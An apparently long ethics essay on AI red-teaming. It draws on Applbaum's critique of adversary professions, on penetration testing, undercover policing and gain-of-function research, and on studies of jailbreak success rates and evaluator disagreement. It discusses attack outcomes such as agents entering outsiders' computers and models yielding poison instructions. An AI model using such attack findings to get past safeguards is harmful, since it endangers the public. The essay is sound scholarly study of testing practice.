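That last argument has some force for a hangman but much less for a red-teamer. Suppose the contractor in the abuse test agrees to elicit tirades about invented people but refuses to elicit one about a real colleague. Her refusal does not make her other tests malicious. They are still acceptable because they wrong nobody. Selectiveness would matter if she went easy on models from companies she liked, because her results would mislead people comparing the models. So she has a reason to test every model equally hard, but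 no reason to accept every method.

According to the MIT notes, Applbaum distinguishes Sanson from Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who used orders and official jargon to avoid facing what he was doing. Sanson knows that he kills people, and his notoriety forces him to explain himself. He is excellent at a job that may be terrible. Applbaum concludes that the rules of a role need not have any moral content. Similarly, calling someone a good red-teamer means that they find weaknesses well, but leaves open whether they should have used a particular method.

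### Narrow reasons and relabelled acts

In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) distinguishes two things that a defender of such roles has to explain. One is why professionals may ignore reasons that would count for anybody else, which he calls the problem of restricted reasons. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer face the same facts, yet each may ignore half of the considerations. The usual explanation is that the system as a whole takes all the considerations into account, so the individuals in it don't have to.

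This claim has stronger and weaker versions. Economists sometimes argue that a market works best if everybody pursues narrow aims. Defenders of armies are more likely to say that it would be better if nobody fought, but if some people will, others should be ready. The case for red-teaming resembles the argument for armies. It would be better if nobody tried to get dangerous material out of AI models, but since some people will, red-teamers should try first.

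Applbaum has two replies to arguments of this kind. First, the defender must show how the narrow efforts add up to something good. In testing, an output is supposed to lead to a report and then to a fix, but this process stops early if the company skips the report, as experts told Ofcom some firms do. Second, even if a society benefits when people behave in a certain way, that does not mean a given person has a reason to do so. It may be healthy for a society to contain a wide range of opinions, including mistaken ones, but that gives nobody a reason to believe something false.

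The other problem is permissible violation, or how a role could allow someone to deceive, coerce or hurt people when this would otherwise be wrong. Applbaum imagines two countries. In Badland, people cheat and poison one another for their own advantage. In Roland, everyone appoints a trustee, who does the cheating and poisoning for them. The people of Roland suffer the same harms, but the trustees are proud of their devotion to duty. Applbaum thinks they have no right to be proud, because a promise to wrong somebody has no moral force, whether someone is hired to kill or to lie.

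Professionals often defend what they do by redescribing it. A lawyer who tries to make a jury believe something false calls it zealous advocacy, and a businessman who breaks his word says he failed to perform a contract. Applbaum argues that the original description still applies. The lawyer is advocating zealously and also trying to deceive the jury, and one can judge the act under either description.

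American professional rules forbid lawyers to be dishonest, but Applbaum (1998) points out in *Are Lawyers Liars?* that the detailed rules define dishonesty much more narrowly than ordinary usage does. In a negotiation, a lawyer may misstate what settlement the client would accept, because by convention this does not count as a statement of material fact. A testing policy could narrow the meaning of "harm" or "exposure" in the same way. If a company counts an output as exposed only after somebody outside the building has seen it, its log may record no exposures in a week when twenty contractors have read hundreds of pages of abuse.

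### Twelve claims in pairs

Applbaum sorts the usual defences into six pairs, using the example of a political strategist who smears an opponent and deceives the voters.

| What may be true | What would justify the smear |
|---|---|
| Opponents and voters expect this sort of thing. | Opponents and voters consent to it. |
| The rules of politics allow it. | Fairness to the players in the game makes it morally permissible. |
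| It does more good than harm. | It leaves nobody worse off on balance, and some people better off. |
| If this strategist refuses, someone else will do it. | If this strategist refuses, someone else will do something worse. |
| The strategist's role requires it. | Morality requires strategists to obey their role. |
| A professional should set aside her own interests. | A professional should set aside her own moral judgement. |

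People easily confuse the two claims in each row. Applbaum argues that the claim on the left might be true but justifies little. He thinks the claim on the right is false, though it would justify a great deal if it were true. It also doesn't follow from the claim on the left. His verdict is about strategists and similar professionals, so it doesn't settle whether any of the claims on the right are true for testers. That depends on facts about the test, and for some tests there is a decent answer to members of the public who complain that they would rather have been asked.

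### When a permission is real

Applbaum does accept that a role can sometimes permit what would otherwise be wrong. His test is whether one could give each person who bears the burden a reason she would accept if she were reasonable. This is stricter than adding up benefits, because a large gain for many people may not give the person burdened any reason to accept it. The test doesn't require anyone's actual agreement, so a tester could meet it without consulting the public. Applbaum admits that it assumes a broadly Kantian view of morality. If utilitarianism is right, there is no deep objection to an adversary profession whose benefits equal its harms.

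Fair play is one way to pass the test. People who willingly benefit from a cooperative scheme should bear their share of its burdens. In poker, a player who enjoys being able to bluff cannot fairly complain when someone bluffs her. If several AI companies agreed to attack one another's models and share the results, a company that had used the others' findings could not fairly object when they attacked its models. Fair play would not justify attacking a hospital's server, because the hospital has not joined the scheme just by being on the internet.

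Another is to show that a moral constraint defeats itself, or that keeping to it would leave some people worse off and nobody better off. This argument supports the biology test fairly well. Suppose a rule against creating records that could endanger the public led companies to release models that no one had tested properly. The rule would expose people to more of the danger it was meant to prevent. The people a leaked record might hurt are roughly the same people an untested model might hurt. If the test lowers the overall risk to each of them, each has a reason to accept it.

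This argument holds only if the test leads to a safer decision and the biologist keeps the chance of a leak low enough to justify the risk. A company eager to release its model is badly placed to judge whether either condition is met. Applbaum thinks adversary professions typically fail conditions like these, and many testing programmes could fail them too.

### What defenders of the role reply

According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, most first-generation philosophers of legal ethics agreed with Applbaum that lawyers had to justify themselves in ordinary moral terms. Later writers have been more sympathetic to the profession.

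In *The Counsel of Rogues?* (2009), Tim Dare defends the standard conception of the lawyer's role and thinks critics have confused it with its abuses. On his view, a lawyer should zealously secure what the law gives the client, but need not pursue every advantage the law fails to prevent. Some complaints about red-teaming may likewise be about excess rather than the role itself. A tester can find out whether a chatbot will produce abuse without collecting the most wounding examples.

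W. Bradley Wendel's defence is political. He argues that people in a free society disagree about justice and need laws to settle what they may do in the meantime, so a lawyer who denies clients their legal rights on personal moral grounds is overruling a decision that belongs to everyone. Luban was not persuaded, and criticised the argument in *Misplaced Fidelity*, his review of Wendel's 2010 book.

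If Wendel is right, it matters who wrote the tester's rules. A civil servant who works within limits set by an elected legislature can say that the public has decided how to balance the risks. A contractor following a company's internal policy cannot say this, because the public had no part in writing the policy and may not even be allowed to read it. The civil servant therefore has a stronger claim to decide on behalf of the people at risk, even if both testers type the same prompt. But a legislature can also license something that wrongs those people.

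Markovits (2003), in *Legal Ethics from the Lawyer's Point of View*, takes the existing rules as given and examines the moral condition of a lawyer who works under them. This approach is useful because people can find parts of their work hard to live with even when the institution they work in is well justified. Markovits does not try to show that the lawyers' rules are right, and the same approach would not show that a doubtful test was permissible.

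### Whom does a tester act against?

Applbaum's adversaries "act for by acting against". The strategist helps a candidate by hurting an opponent who does not want to be attacked. A red team attacks a company's model at the company's request, so its nominal opponent is also its client and wants it to succeed. A large part of Applbaum's critique therefore does not apply to testers. The contractor in the abuse test does nothing to the developer that the developer has not requested, and if the tirade is about invented people, she does not have to justify it to anyone else.

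Testing that affects outsiders is different. Applbaum thinks it violates people to deny or damage their capacity to act as moral agents, and deception is one of his main examples. An AI agent that tricks a stranger into revealing a password commits this violation as plainly as a dishonest campaign does. Exposing people to a small risk from a stored record is less like a violation, but they still deserve a reason for it.

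Outsiders whom a safety test might harm are worse off in one respect than the opponent in a courtroom. The opponent has a lawyer, and the case for the adversary system depends on both sides having one. In a safety test, the red team looks for weaknesses and the developer defends the model, but quite possibly nobody speaks for the owner of a computer that the agent might reach. The red team and the developer also work for the same company, so they are not really opposing sides. Testers therefore cannot leave outsiders' interests to the other side, as a lawyer might claim to do.

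### Five arguments from the laboratory

"Someone else will do it anyway" sometimes means that if the contractor refuses a shift, another contractor will take it. That is probably true, as it would have been of Sanson's job, but it shows only that her refusal would not prevent the output. Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who badly needs work and is offered a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. If George turns it down, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought that even if the world would be slightly safer with George in the job, a moral theory that treated the decision as obvious had missed something.

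The remark may instead be about criminals, who will try to get the same material from the model once it is public. This is a better argument, because the contractor's report might stop them and her restraint would not. But outsiders usually have no access to the model before release, so the biology test could produce the first record of its kind. In the image test, criminals might well make other pictures, but that would not lessen the wrong to a child whose likeness appears in this one.

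A company that commissions an attack on its own chatbot has consented to it and cannot complain, and the same is true of whoever owns the practice network in the agent test. But owners can waive only their own rights. They cannot consent for a child in a training photograph or a business whose server the agent finds. Internet users do not consent to attacks by expecting them, just as people who live in a city with many burglars do not consent to burglary.

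"It is only an evaluation" can be a good defense when everyone the act affects either shares that understanding or loses nothing by it, because the act itself is then different. An actor who threatens another actor on stage has not threatened anyone. A contractor who types a cruel message to a chatbot is not being cruel to a person, and a volunteer who has agreed to receive fake phishing emails can hardly object that one was deceptive. But if the agent enters the computer of a stranger who has never heard of the evaluation, that is still a break-in, even though the researcher can truthfully call it an evaluation.

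A tester who says "My job is to test and others decide" is partly right. Testers see only some of the evidence, and a company or government may have good reasons to release a model despite a worrying result. A tester who exaggerated her findings to force a delay would be making a decision that isn't hers. Applbaum discusses a similar view among British civil servants, which he compares with the loyalty of the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. He thinks officials have to judge whether their instructions are just and whether the people giving them are entitled to give them.

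The argument also covers only the decision about release. Applbaum distinguishes between designing a system that allows an act and performing the act. The manager who approved the biology test allowed the biologist to make hazardous records, but the biologist makes them, and she cannot pass responsibility for that to whoever reads the report. If she learns that no one reads the reports, she can no longer assume that somebody else is weighing the danger against the benefit.

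The strongest argument is that the system as a whole is safer, and this may well be true of AI testing. But it leaves a gap like the one Wasserman found in Luban. Testing in general can make models safer while a particular test adds nothing, because it repeats an earlier one or because the company has already decided what to do. A tester who relies on the benefits of the whole system needs to explain what her test contributes to them.

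She also needs to consider who would be harmed. In the biology test, the people at risk from a leak also stand to gain from a safer model. In the agent test, the harm is spread much less evenly. If the agent breaks into a small firm's computers, the firm may lose a week's work, while it benefits from any improvement in AI safety only as much as everyone else does. Even if the public is better off overall, the owner could reasonably object that this doesn't justify making his firm bear the loss.

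## What do older professions with similar permissions show?

Penetration testers break into computer systems, undercover police officers take part in crimes, and biodefence scientists grow dangerous germs, all with permission. These professions have had decades to settle who grants permission, what it covers, what it never covers, and who is responsible when something goes wrong. AI testers can learn at least as much from these professions' failures as from their rules.

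### Breaking in with the owner's consent

An organisation can find out how easily criminals could get in by paying a penetration tester to try. The owner consents in writing, and the two sides agree on rules of engagement. These normally list the systems or buildings the tester may attack, the methods and hours allowed, and someone to call if there is trouble. The owner's consent permits what would otherwise be hacking or burglary, but only within those limits. For example, a tester who finds a connection from the client's network to a supplier's has no more right than a stranger to follow it.

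All this assumes the client has the authority to consent, which was in dispute in Iowa in 2019. The Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, had hired the security firm Coalfire Labs to test its defences. The two employees who did the work wrote in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) that their client had authorised physical tests at five locations. One night in September 2019 they entered the Dallas County Courthouse, an alarm went off, and officers arrived.

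The testers' lawyer, Diaz, writes in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (2026) that six law enforcement officials had told the men they were free to go. The county sheriff, Chad Leonard, then ordered their arrest. Prosecutors charged them with burglary and possession of burglary tools, and dropped the last of the charges in early 2020 (*Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared*, Security Today, 2020).

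The sheriff argued that the courthouse belonged to the county, so the state had no power to let anyone break into it. The Judicial Branch held court in the building but did not own it. Its officials also said they had not expected the test to include forced entry. A clearer contract might have prevented the dispute over what the branch had agreed to, but only the county could have settled in advance whether the branch was entitled to agree to it.

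In January 2026 Dallas County agreed to pay De Mercurio and Wynn $600,000 to settle their lawsuit. The settlement ended the case without a court deciding whether a state body could give consent for a county building, though the two men take it to confirm that their work was authorised. It is hard to see what more they could have done that night. Yet they were the ones who went to jail, not whoever had drafted or signed their employer's contract.

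The abuse test fits this arrangement well because the developer has asked for the attack and can say in writing what the contractor may do. But control of an AI product can be divided, much as control of the courthouse was. One company may train the model, another may build a product on it, and a third may own the servers. A contractor with a letter from the second company might not have permission from the other two.

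The comparison is weaker for the biology test, because an owner can waive only its own rights. If the biologist downloads a model that anyone may run, she can test it without asking the developer, but her records will be just as dangerous to the public as if she had a contract.

The effectiveness of written limits also depends on who has to follow them. A human tester can read a contract and stop at the edge of the client's network. The researcher in the agent test can put the same limits in her agent's instructions, but she cannot count on the agent to follow them, since she is running the test partly to find out what it will do. She therefore needs a network the agent cannot leave, as well as written limits.

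### Crimes that police may commit

The targets of undercover police do not consent. Joh (2009), in *Breaking the Law to Enforce It*, uses the term "authorized criminality" for conduct by undercover officers that would be criminal outside the investigation. American officers have bought and sold drugs, laundered money for cartels, printed counterfeit notes and lied under oath. They do so to give suspects an opportunity to commit a crime or to keep their cover, because criminals test newcomers by inviting them to break the law.

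In the United States, the legal basis for this is mostly the public authority defence, which every jurisdiction recognises. The officer's act must be authorised and necessary, and in some places also proportionate. Prosecutors hardly ever charge undercover officers, so courts have rarely had to define its limits. Before an operation, some officers get a letter from a prosecutor promising not to charge them.

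The FBI's written rules allow the head of a field office to let undercover agents pay bribes, buy stolen goods or launder up to $1 million in no more than five transactions. Agents may deliver drugs as long as the drugs do not enter commerce. They may not entrap people, use illegal wiretaps, or commit violence except in self-defence. More serious crimes need approval from a committee and a senior official in Washington. Whoever approves a crime must think it is needed to get evidence not otherwise reasonably available, to protect the agent's cover, or to prevent death or serious injury.

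The condition on drug deliveries would make sense for the biology test, because it lets the agent handle something dangerous only if it never reaches the public. The FBI's rules are weak because they are internal guidance, which the department can change at will and no outsider can enforce. An AI company's rules could easily have the same weakness. Local police forces, where most American officers work, often had even less guidance. In a 1994 survey of 89 departments that Joh describes, all did undercover work but only 62 had written guidelines, and most of those were mainly about procedure, such as how to fill in forms and sign out equipment.

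Other democracies have left less to police discretion. In Italy, undercover officers who break the law are criminally liable unless a statute exempts that particular offence. Canada's supreme court held in 1999 that officers who had offered to sell hashish were not clearly immune from prosecution, because Parliament had exempted possessing drugs undercover but not selling them. Parliament then passed a general defence for acts that are reasonable and proportional. The defence never covers causing death or bodily harm, violating someone's sexual integrity, or wilfully obstructing justice. Police forces must publish annual reports on how they use it.

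### Necessity and proportionality in British law

The UK's *Covert Human Intelligence Sources (Criminal Conduct) Act 2021* lets designated officials authorise undercover officers and informants in advance to commit crimes. These officials work for fourteen kinds of public body, including the Food Standards Agency and the Gambling Commission as well as police forces and the intelligence services.

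An official must believe that the crime is necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting crime or preventing disorder, or for the country's economic well-being, and that it is proportionate to its aim. They must also consider whether lawful conduct could reasonably achieve the same thing. The authorisation covers only the activities, source and operation it describes. If an AI company adopted the same form, it could not authorise the image test with only the instruction "red-team the image model". Somebody would have to write down what the tester may try to produce and why milder outputs would not be enough.

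Unlike the Canadian law, the Act contains no list of crimes that officials can never authorise. A minister can ban particular kinds of conduct by order, and officials must take human rights law into account. The government opposed a list, arguing that gangs would use it to expose informants by asking newcomers to commit one of the forbidden crimes. This worry is reasonable, although Canada has managed with a list. It applies much less to AI testing. Attackers might learn from a public list of outputs that testers will never elicit where a model had gone untested, but the list would not endanger testers.

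Under the Act, officials have seven days to notify a Judicial Commissioner, an independent overseer, that they have authorised a crime. They do not have to wait for the commissioner's approval, so the crime may be over before anyone outside the organisation hears of it. Victims can still claim criminal injuries compensation from the state, even though the authorisation makes the conduct lawful.

Joh points out that necessity is hard to judge in a long investigation whose course nobody can predict. An officer who launders money in March may not know until December whether doing so helped the investigation. Exploratory red-teaming has the same difficulty, because testers explore when they don't know in advance which outputs will be informative. One remedy is to give short permissions and review them often. FBI undercover operations, for example, can ordinarily run for up to six months before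 they must be renewed.

### The Special Demonstration Squad

In July 1968, London's Metropolitan Police set up what became the Special Demonstration Squad to gather intelligence about an anti-Vietnam War demonstration planned for that October. The operation succeeded, and the police kept the squad going for another forty years. Its officers joined political groups under false names, and many stayed for years.

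The Undercover Policing Inquiry's *Tranche 1 Interim Report* (2023), by the retired judge Sir John Mitting, covers the squad's first fourteen years. He found that the squad's reports had helped uniformed police prepare for protests, but that their contribution "should not be overstated". Before a violent clash at Lewisham in 1977, for instance, the far-right National Front had told the police about its march well in advance, and everyone knew left-wing groups would try to stop it. The squad only confirmed this, though it did help commanders decide where to put their officers.

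Two senior officers who had planned the policing of demonstrations in the 1970s told the Inquiry that intelligence assessments had been very valuable to them. But neither had known that the squad existed, so they could not say how much of that value came from it. Few records of those assessments survive. Mitting identified thirteen incidents between 1975 and 1980 that police had handled successfully thanks to advance intelligence. For seven of them, he found no surviving evidence that the squad had reported anything.

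Mitting concluded that the police could have achieved much of the same result by less intrusive means (quoted in intelligencehistory, *Undercover Policing Inquiry concludes Special Demonstration Squad should have been shut down*). He thought that the police should have disbanded the Special Demonstration Squad in the 1970s, and that only three of the more than 1,000 groups it infiltrated were legitimate targets (Garden Court Chambers, *The end did not justify the means*).

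The original permission was for one event, and a red-teaming programme could drift in the same way. A company might authorise a team to elicit dangerous answers before one release and then never ask whether the next thousand answers are still useful. If the people who decide on releases do not know which findings came from which test, they will be no better able to answer that question than the two senior officers were.

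Discussing the squad's records, Mitting acknowledged that people disagree about whether the security service should have kept so much personal information for so long, but said that without it he could not have reconstructed accurately what had happened. Testers face a similar problem, because deleting hazardous transcripts protects the public from a leak but also destroys evidence of what the testers did. A company could delete the most dangerous text and keep the prompts, the authorisations and a description of each result. This would lose some detail but leave an investigator with some evidence.

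### Abuse of the role

Officers also used their false identities to begin sexual relationships with women they met undercover. The Justice Gap's *The uncertain future of the Spycops inquiry* describes an internal police document, probably from 2014 or 2015, which recorded 24 allegations against 19 officers. In it, the police acknowledged that officers had done this partly to strengthen their cover and partly "for their own gratification", and accepted that it was a corporate failing. The Inquiry has since identified seven more officers, and a campaign group representing the women says at least 60 were deceived.

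Strengthening their cover is a real reason for undercover officers to do some things, which made it a useful excuse. Outsiders could not easily tell an officer who needed to be convincing from one who wanted a girlfriend, and because the operation was secret, almost everyone was an outsider. A tester who elicits cruel or sexual material out of private interest can likewise say that the model needed thorough testing. Most testers surely have no such interest, but the job would attract the few who do, and an employer that looks only at success rates would not notice them.

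The squad's officers also used the names of dead children without telling their families. The children could not be hurt, but their relatives had strong grounds to object, and the police could have invented names instead. A tester who puts a real child's photograph into an image model does something similar to a family, and has even less excuse if an invented face would work.

Few people have answered for the squad's conduct, and it took decades for anyone to do so. The government set up the Inquiry in 2015, after activists, journalists and several of the deceived women had exposed the officers. In 2022 one former officer told the Inquiry that he had had no sexual relationships while undercover. He admitted to one only in 2026, after a member of the public came forward. In July 2026 the Home Office began consulting on the Inquiry's scope and format in *Future of the Undercover Policing Inquiry*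 (2026). The campaign group Police Spies Out of Lives fears that the government wants to stop the Inquiry before it examines a more recent undercover unit.

Secrecy can protect an organisation even in court. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, ran a neo-Nazi informant who allegedly attacked his partner with a machete and used his status to control her. A 2026 investigation found that MI5 had misled three courts about what it had told a journalist about him (Associated Press, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*, 2026). The deception came to light because the BBC had a recording of an MI5 officer discussing the man (JNS, *Britain's MI5 security agency admits officers gave false evidence*). Organisations that put AI testers under non-disclosure agreements have a similar power to control the evidence against themselves.

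AI testing differs from police work in ways that mostly make it easier to defend. The contractor in the abuse test deceives a program, whereas the officers deceived women who loved them. A defendant can complain of entrapment if police talked him into a crime, but a red-teamer is supposed to talk the model into misbehaving, and nobody goes to prison if she succeeds. However, a developer has less reason than police to claim that it had no choice. Police argue that they cannot investigate secret, consensual crimes such as bribery without deception, while a developer has its own model on its own computers and can examine it however it likes.

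Parliament decides what British police may do, while a contractor has only a company's permission. The legal powers of undercover police, which are themselves flawed, are therefore not a precedent for letting a company authorise its own staff to commit crimes.

### Germs for protective purposes

Biodefence scientists study diseases that an enemy might use as weapons, so that their country can prepare vaccines, treatments and detectors. Their permission comes from the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Under Article I, states promise never to develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic means preventing disease. A few vials of anthrax for testing a vaccine may be lawful, but a tonne of it is not, even if a biodefence scientist keeps it.

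Article I also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents in war, with no exception for protective purposes. In 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, with no live germs in it, to learn how dangerous the original was. American officials had disagreed about whether the treaty allowed this. Some saw it as defensive research, while others thought a bomblet was a weapon even if its builders only wanted to measure it. A capability researcher who builds the best attacking agent she can, in order to measure the threat, faces much the same disagreement.

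Each government decides whether its own work is protective. The treaty has no inspectorate. A state can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but any permanent member can veto action. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. For more than a decade, the authorities blamed contaminated meat.

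Honest programmes have dangers too. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, and that he had got the anthrax through his work on protecting people from it. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council review later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

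### The bird flu experiments

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported making versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans. This is called gain-of-function research because it gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic and which changes in wild viruses should worry people. Critics replied that an accident, or someone copying the method, could start a pandemic.

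In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause, which ended up lasting about a year. A World Health Organization meeting in February favoured eventual publication in full, partly because nobody had a practical way to share the details only with scientists who needed them. In March the board reviewed revised papers and changed its advice, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper abroad. The journals had published both papers by June.

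The viruses had already been made when the board met, so its members could advise only on who should read about them. The harder question was whether anyone should have made them. A company would make the same mistake if it reviewed its biologist's transcripts only before publication, because it should worry most about a leak of the version it never meant to publish.

Scientists also disagreed about the size of the danger. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of such work in one laboratory would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths, a figure that multiplies the small chance of a pandemic by the number of people it would kill. Fouchier calculated in reply that a laboratory accident of this kind would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. He knew his laboratory's precautions better than his critics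 did, but he also had the most to lose if they were right. Such a wide gap between the estimates is a good reason not to leave the assessment of the risk to either side.

American policy has gradually moved the decision to run a risky experiment earlier and away from the researcher. In 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017 and required the health department to review the riskiest projects before funding them. A broader policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect in May 2025. The day before it did, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and told officials to write stricter rules within 120 days. Under the order, institutions that broke the rules could lose eligibility for federal life-science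 grants for up to five years.

These policies are enforced mainly through conditions on public funding, so they have had little effect on privately funded research. A similar policy for AI would miss most of the testing, because the largest developers fund their own. Biodefence also restricts who may do the work. American scientists who handle the most dangerous pathogens must pass a government security check, and their laboratories must register. A contractor who tests a chatbot with questions about the same pathogens may only have to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

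A dangerous AI answer is like a pathogen in that a single escape can be enough to harm people who may have no connection with the test. It is less dangerous in one respect, because text harms nobody until someone acts on it, which may take skill and equipment, while a virus can spread through breathing alone. But text is far easier to copy. A laboratory can sterilise its freezers when a project ends, whereas testers have no way to find every copy of a transcript once it is on the internet.

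## Is the harmful output needed, and is it worth the risk?

Nobody can take back a leaked transcript, so testers need a good reason to create a dangerous one. British officials who let undercover officers commit crimes must consider whether the crime is necessary and proportionate, and testers can ask the same about a harmful output. The output is necessary if no less harmful method would serve the test's purpose adequately, and proportionate if the test's expected good is large enough to justify its expected harm.

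A test can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose the biologist needs a real answer to find out whether a model can explain a certain laboratory step, but the developer has already decided never to release the model. The answer is necessary for her purpose but would do hardly any good, so the test is disproportionate. Or suppose the contractor in the abuse test collects ten thousand racist tirades when two hundred would have led to the same fix. The good may still outweigh the harm, but nearly all the tirades are unnecessary.

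Whether a harmful output is needed also depends on how people describe the purpose of the test. A red-teamer testing whether a safeguard holds has the answer as soon as the model starts to comply, and can often stop it after a sentence or two. The biologist is measuring capability, so she may have to read on to see whether the answer is right. If her employer describes the purpose as "learning what the model can do", every further answer will seem necessary, because each one teaches her something. A narrower purpose, such as deciding whether to restrict access to the model, gives her a point at which to stop.

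### A worked example

Proportionality is easier to discuss with numbers. The ones below are purely illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| f | Chance that the test finds a fault | 0.2 |
| r | Chance that the developer then fixes it | 0.5 |
| q | Chance that the fault would cause the damage if nobody fixed it | 0.001 |
| e | Chance that the test's records leak | 0.0001 |
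| u | Chance that a leak would cause the damage | 0.01 |
| D | Size of the damage | D |

The expected benefit is f × r × q × D = 0.0001 D, and the expected harm is e × u × D = 0.000001 D, so the benefit is 100 times the harm. If the damage D would be a million deaths, then on average a test like this prevents 100 deaths and causes one.

The sum ignores the tester's distress and any wrong to people whom an output depicts, and it assumes that a leak and an unfixed fault would do equal damage. It also counts only faults that the developer would not have found and fixed anyway. But it shows how much depends on r. If the developer fixes only one in 200 of the faults that the test finds, r is 0.005 and the expected benefit only equals the expected harm. If the developer never fixes anything, no amount of security can make the test worthwhile, because even a tiny chance of a leak brings risk and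 no benefit.

### How often findings lead to fixes

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* asked whether red-teaming was "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. It examined six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. All six exposed problematic or risky behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model.

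That does not show that the exercises were useless, since a developer that fixes a fault before releasing the model has used the test as intended. The more serious problem was that developers often published too little about their fixes for outsiders to tell whether they had worked. The researchers relied on public reports, so they may have missed fixes that companies made quietly, and the exercises all took place in 2023 or earlier. They also found that in every case, red-teaming had revealed harms that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They objected to people who offered red-teaming as an answer to every worry about AI.

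They also gave a reason why r might be low for the most serious faults. A company's own red team may never recommend blocking a release, because its employer wants to release the model. An outside team may be more willing to recommend it but usually has no power to block the release.

A flaw is much more likely to be fixed when the harmful outputs are themselves used as training data. In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, the researchers trained new models on the crowdworkers' results, so the benefit did not depend on a manager reading a report. Automated red-teaming that supplies attacks for training has the same advantage, but it also requires thousands of harmful outputs, so it is more important to ask when additional outputs stop helping.

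Outsiders have little basis for estimating r, but a developer could work it out from its own records by counting the faults that testers reported, the ones it fixed, and the ones that stayed fixed when retested. A company that defends its testing as proportionate ought to be able to produce those figures, at least for an auditor.

### How well testers can measure harm

The chance of finding a fault, f, is uncertain too, because it depends on how testers word their instructions. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 simulated attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. When the instructions included examples of what to look for, 21.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was 18.0% for short instructions, 14.9% for medium-length ones and 19.2% for long ones. Switching to a different kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly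 as much as switching to a different target model (about 1.31).

Some of these differences may have other causes. The researchers chose the kind of harm for each test, but the examples came with the original instructions, which also differed in other ways. Even so, a company that finds few faults can't be sure whether its model is safe or its instructions are badly written. Better instructions may also reduce the number of harmful outputs needed to find the same faults.

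This study had to meet the same conditions as any other test. About 17% of the attacks succeeded, producing roughly 3,600 harmful replies, and at least one reply contained usable detail about making a poison. The researchers shortened the examples they published, kept the full collection private, and offered it on request to other researchers and to safety teams at the affected companies. While checking the replies, they read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm.

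The number of attacks in this study of wording is fairly easy to defend, because it takes a couple of thousand attacks in each group to establish a difference of three percentage points. The researchers also had a reason to include dangerous topics, because attacks on the most dangerous ones had different results. On GLM-5.2, one of the target models, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general and only 5.3% when they named a specific, severe harm. A study of milder topics would probably have missed this.

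Feffer and colleagues attacked only models whose licences allowed it or whose owners had given them access. They asked several other companies for permission to test closed models but got no reply, so they didn't test them. This respected the owners but narrowed the results. If every test required permission, a company could avoid independent scrutiny by not replying. An owner's permission also doesn't make a test necessary or proportionate.

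Testers also disagree about which replies are harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. The researchers then had eight automated evaluators judge identical replies. Of one model's 520 replies, one evaluator counted 1.9% as successful attacks, another counted 7.7%, and a human reader counted 5.0%. The first evaluator missed many replies containing fake news or fake reviews, and the second flagged many refusals, apparently because the refusals mentioned bombs.

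The two evaluators even disagreed about which of two models was easier to attack. The experiment used two older models and a single human reader, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the gap. If a different evaluator can change the measured success rate fourfold, a company should be cautious about saying one method finds 20% of faults and another 18%.

The rule the human reader used to judge replies helps decide how much output a test needs. A reply to a request for help with a weapon counted as a failure of the safeguard if it gave steps, even if they would not have worked. Fake news counted only if it was plausible enough to do harm. Under this rule, a red-teamer who asks about weapons has no reason to keep pressing until the instructions are correct.

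### Detecting a harmful model without using it

The image test is the hardest to defend as necessary if the information is available another way, and US law forbids generating CSAM even for a test. But platforms and developers urgently need to know which models can produce it. Zewe writes in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* that reports of AI-generated CSAM to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children rose from 67,000 in 2024 to over 1.5 million in 2025.

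Part of the danger comes from LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adaptors, small add-on files that specialise an existing image model. A hobbyist might train one to imitate watercolours, but offenders train and share adaptors that produce images of abuse. Websites that host adaptors want to catch the harmful ones before anybody downloads them.

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, a paper from MIT, Boston University and the child-safety charity Thorn, propose a method called Gaussian probing. It takes advantage of how these image models work. They start with random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture emerges. The method has five steps:

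1. The auditor adds the adaptor to the image model it was made for.
2. The auditor feeds in random noise, without a prompt.
3. As the model processes the noise, a program records the values inside certain layers.
4. The program averages those values over the steps, and then over many samples of noise.
5. A simple classifier compares the result with results from adaptors whose purpose the auditor already knows.

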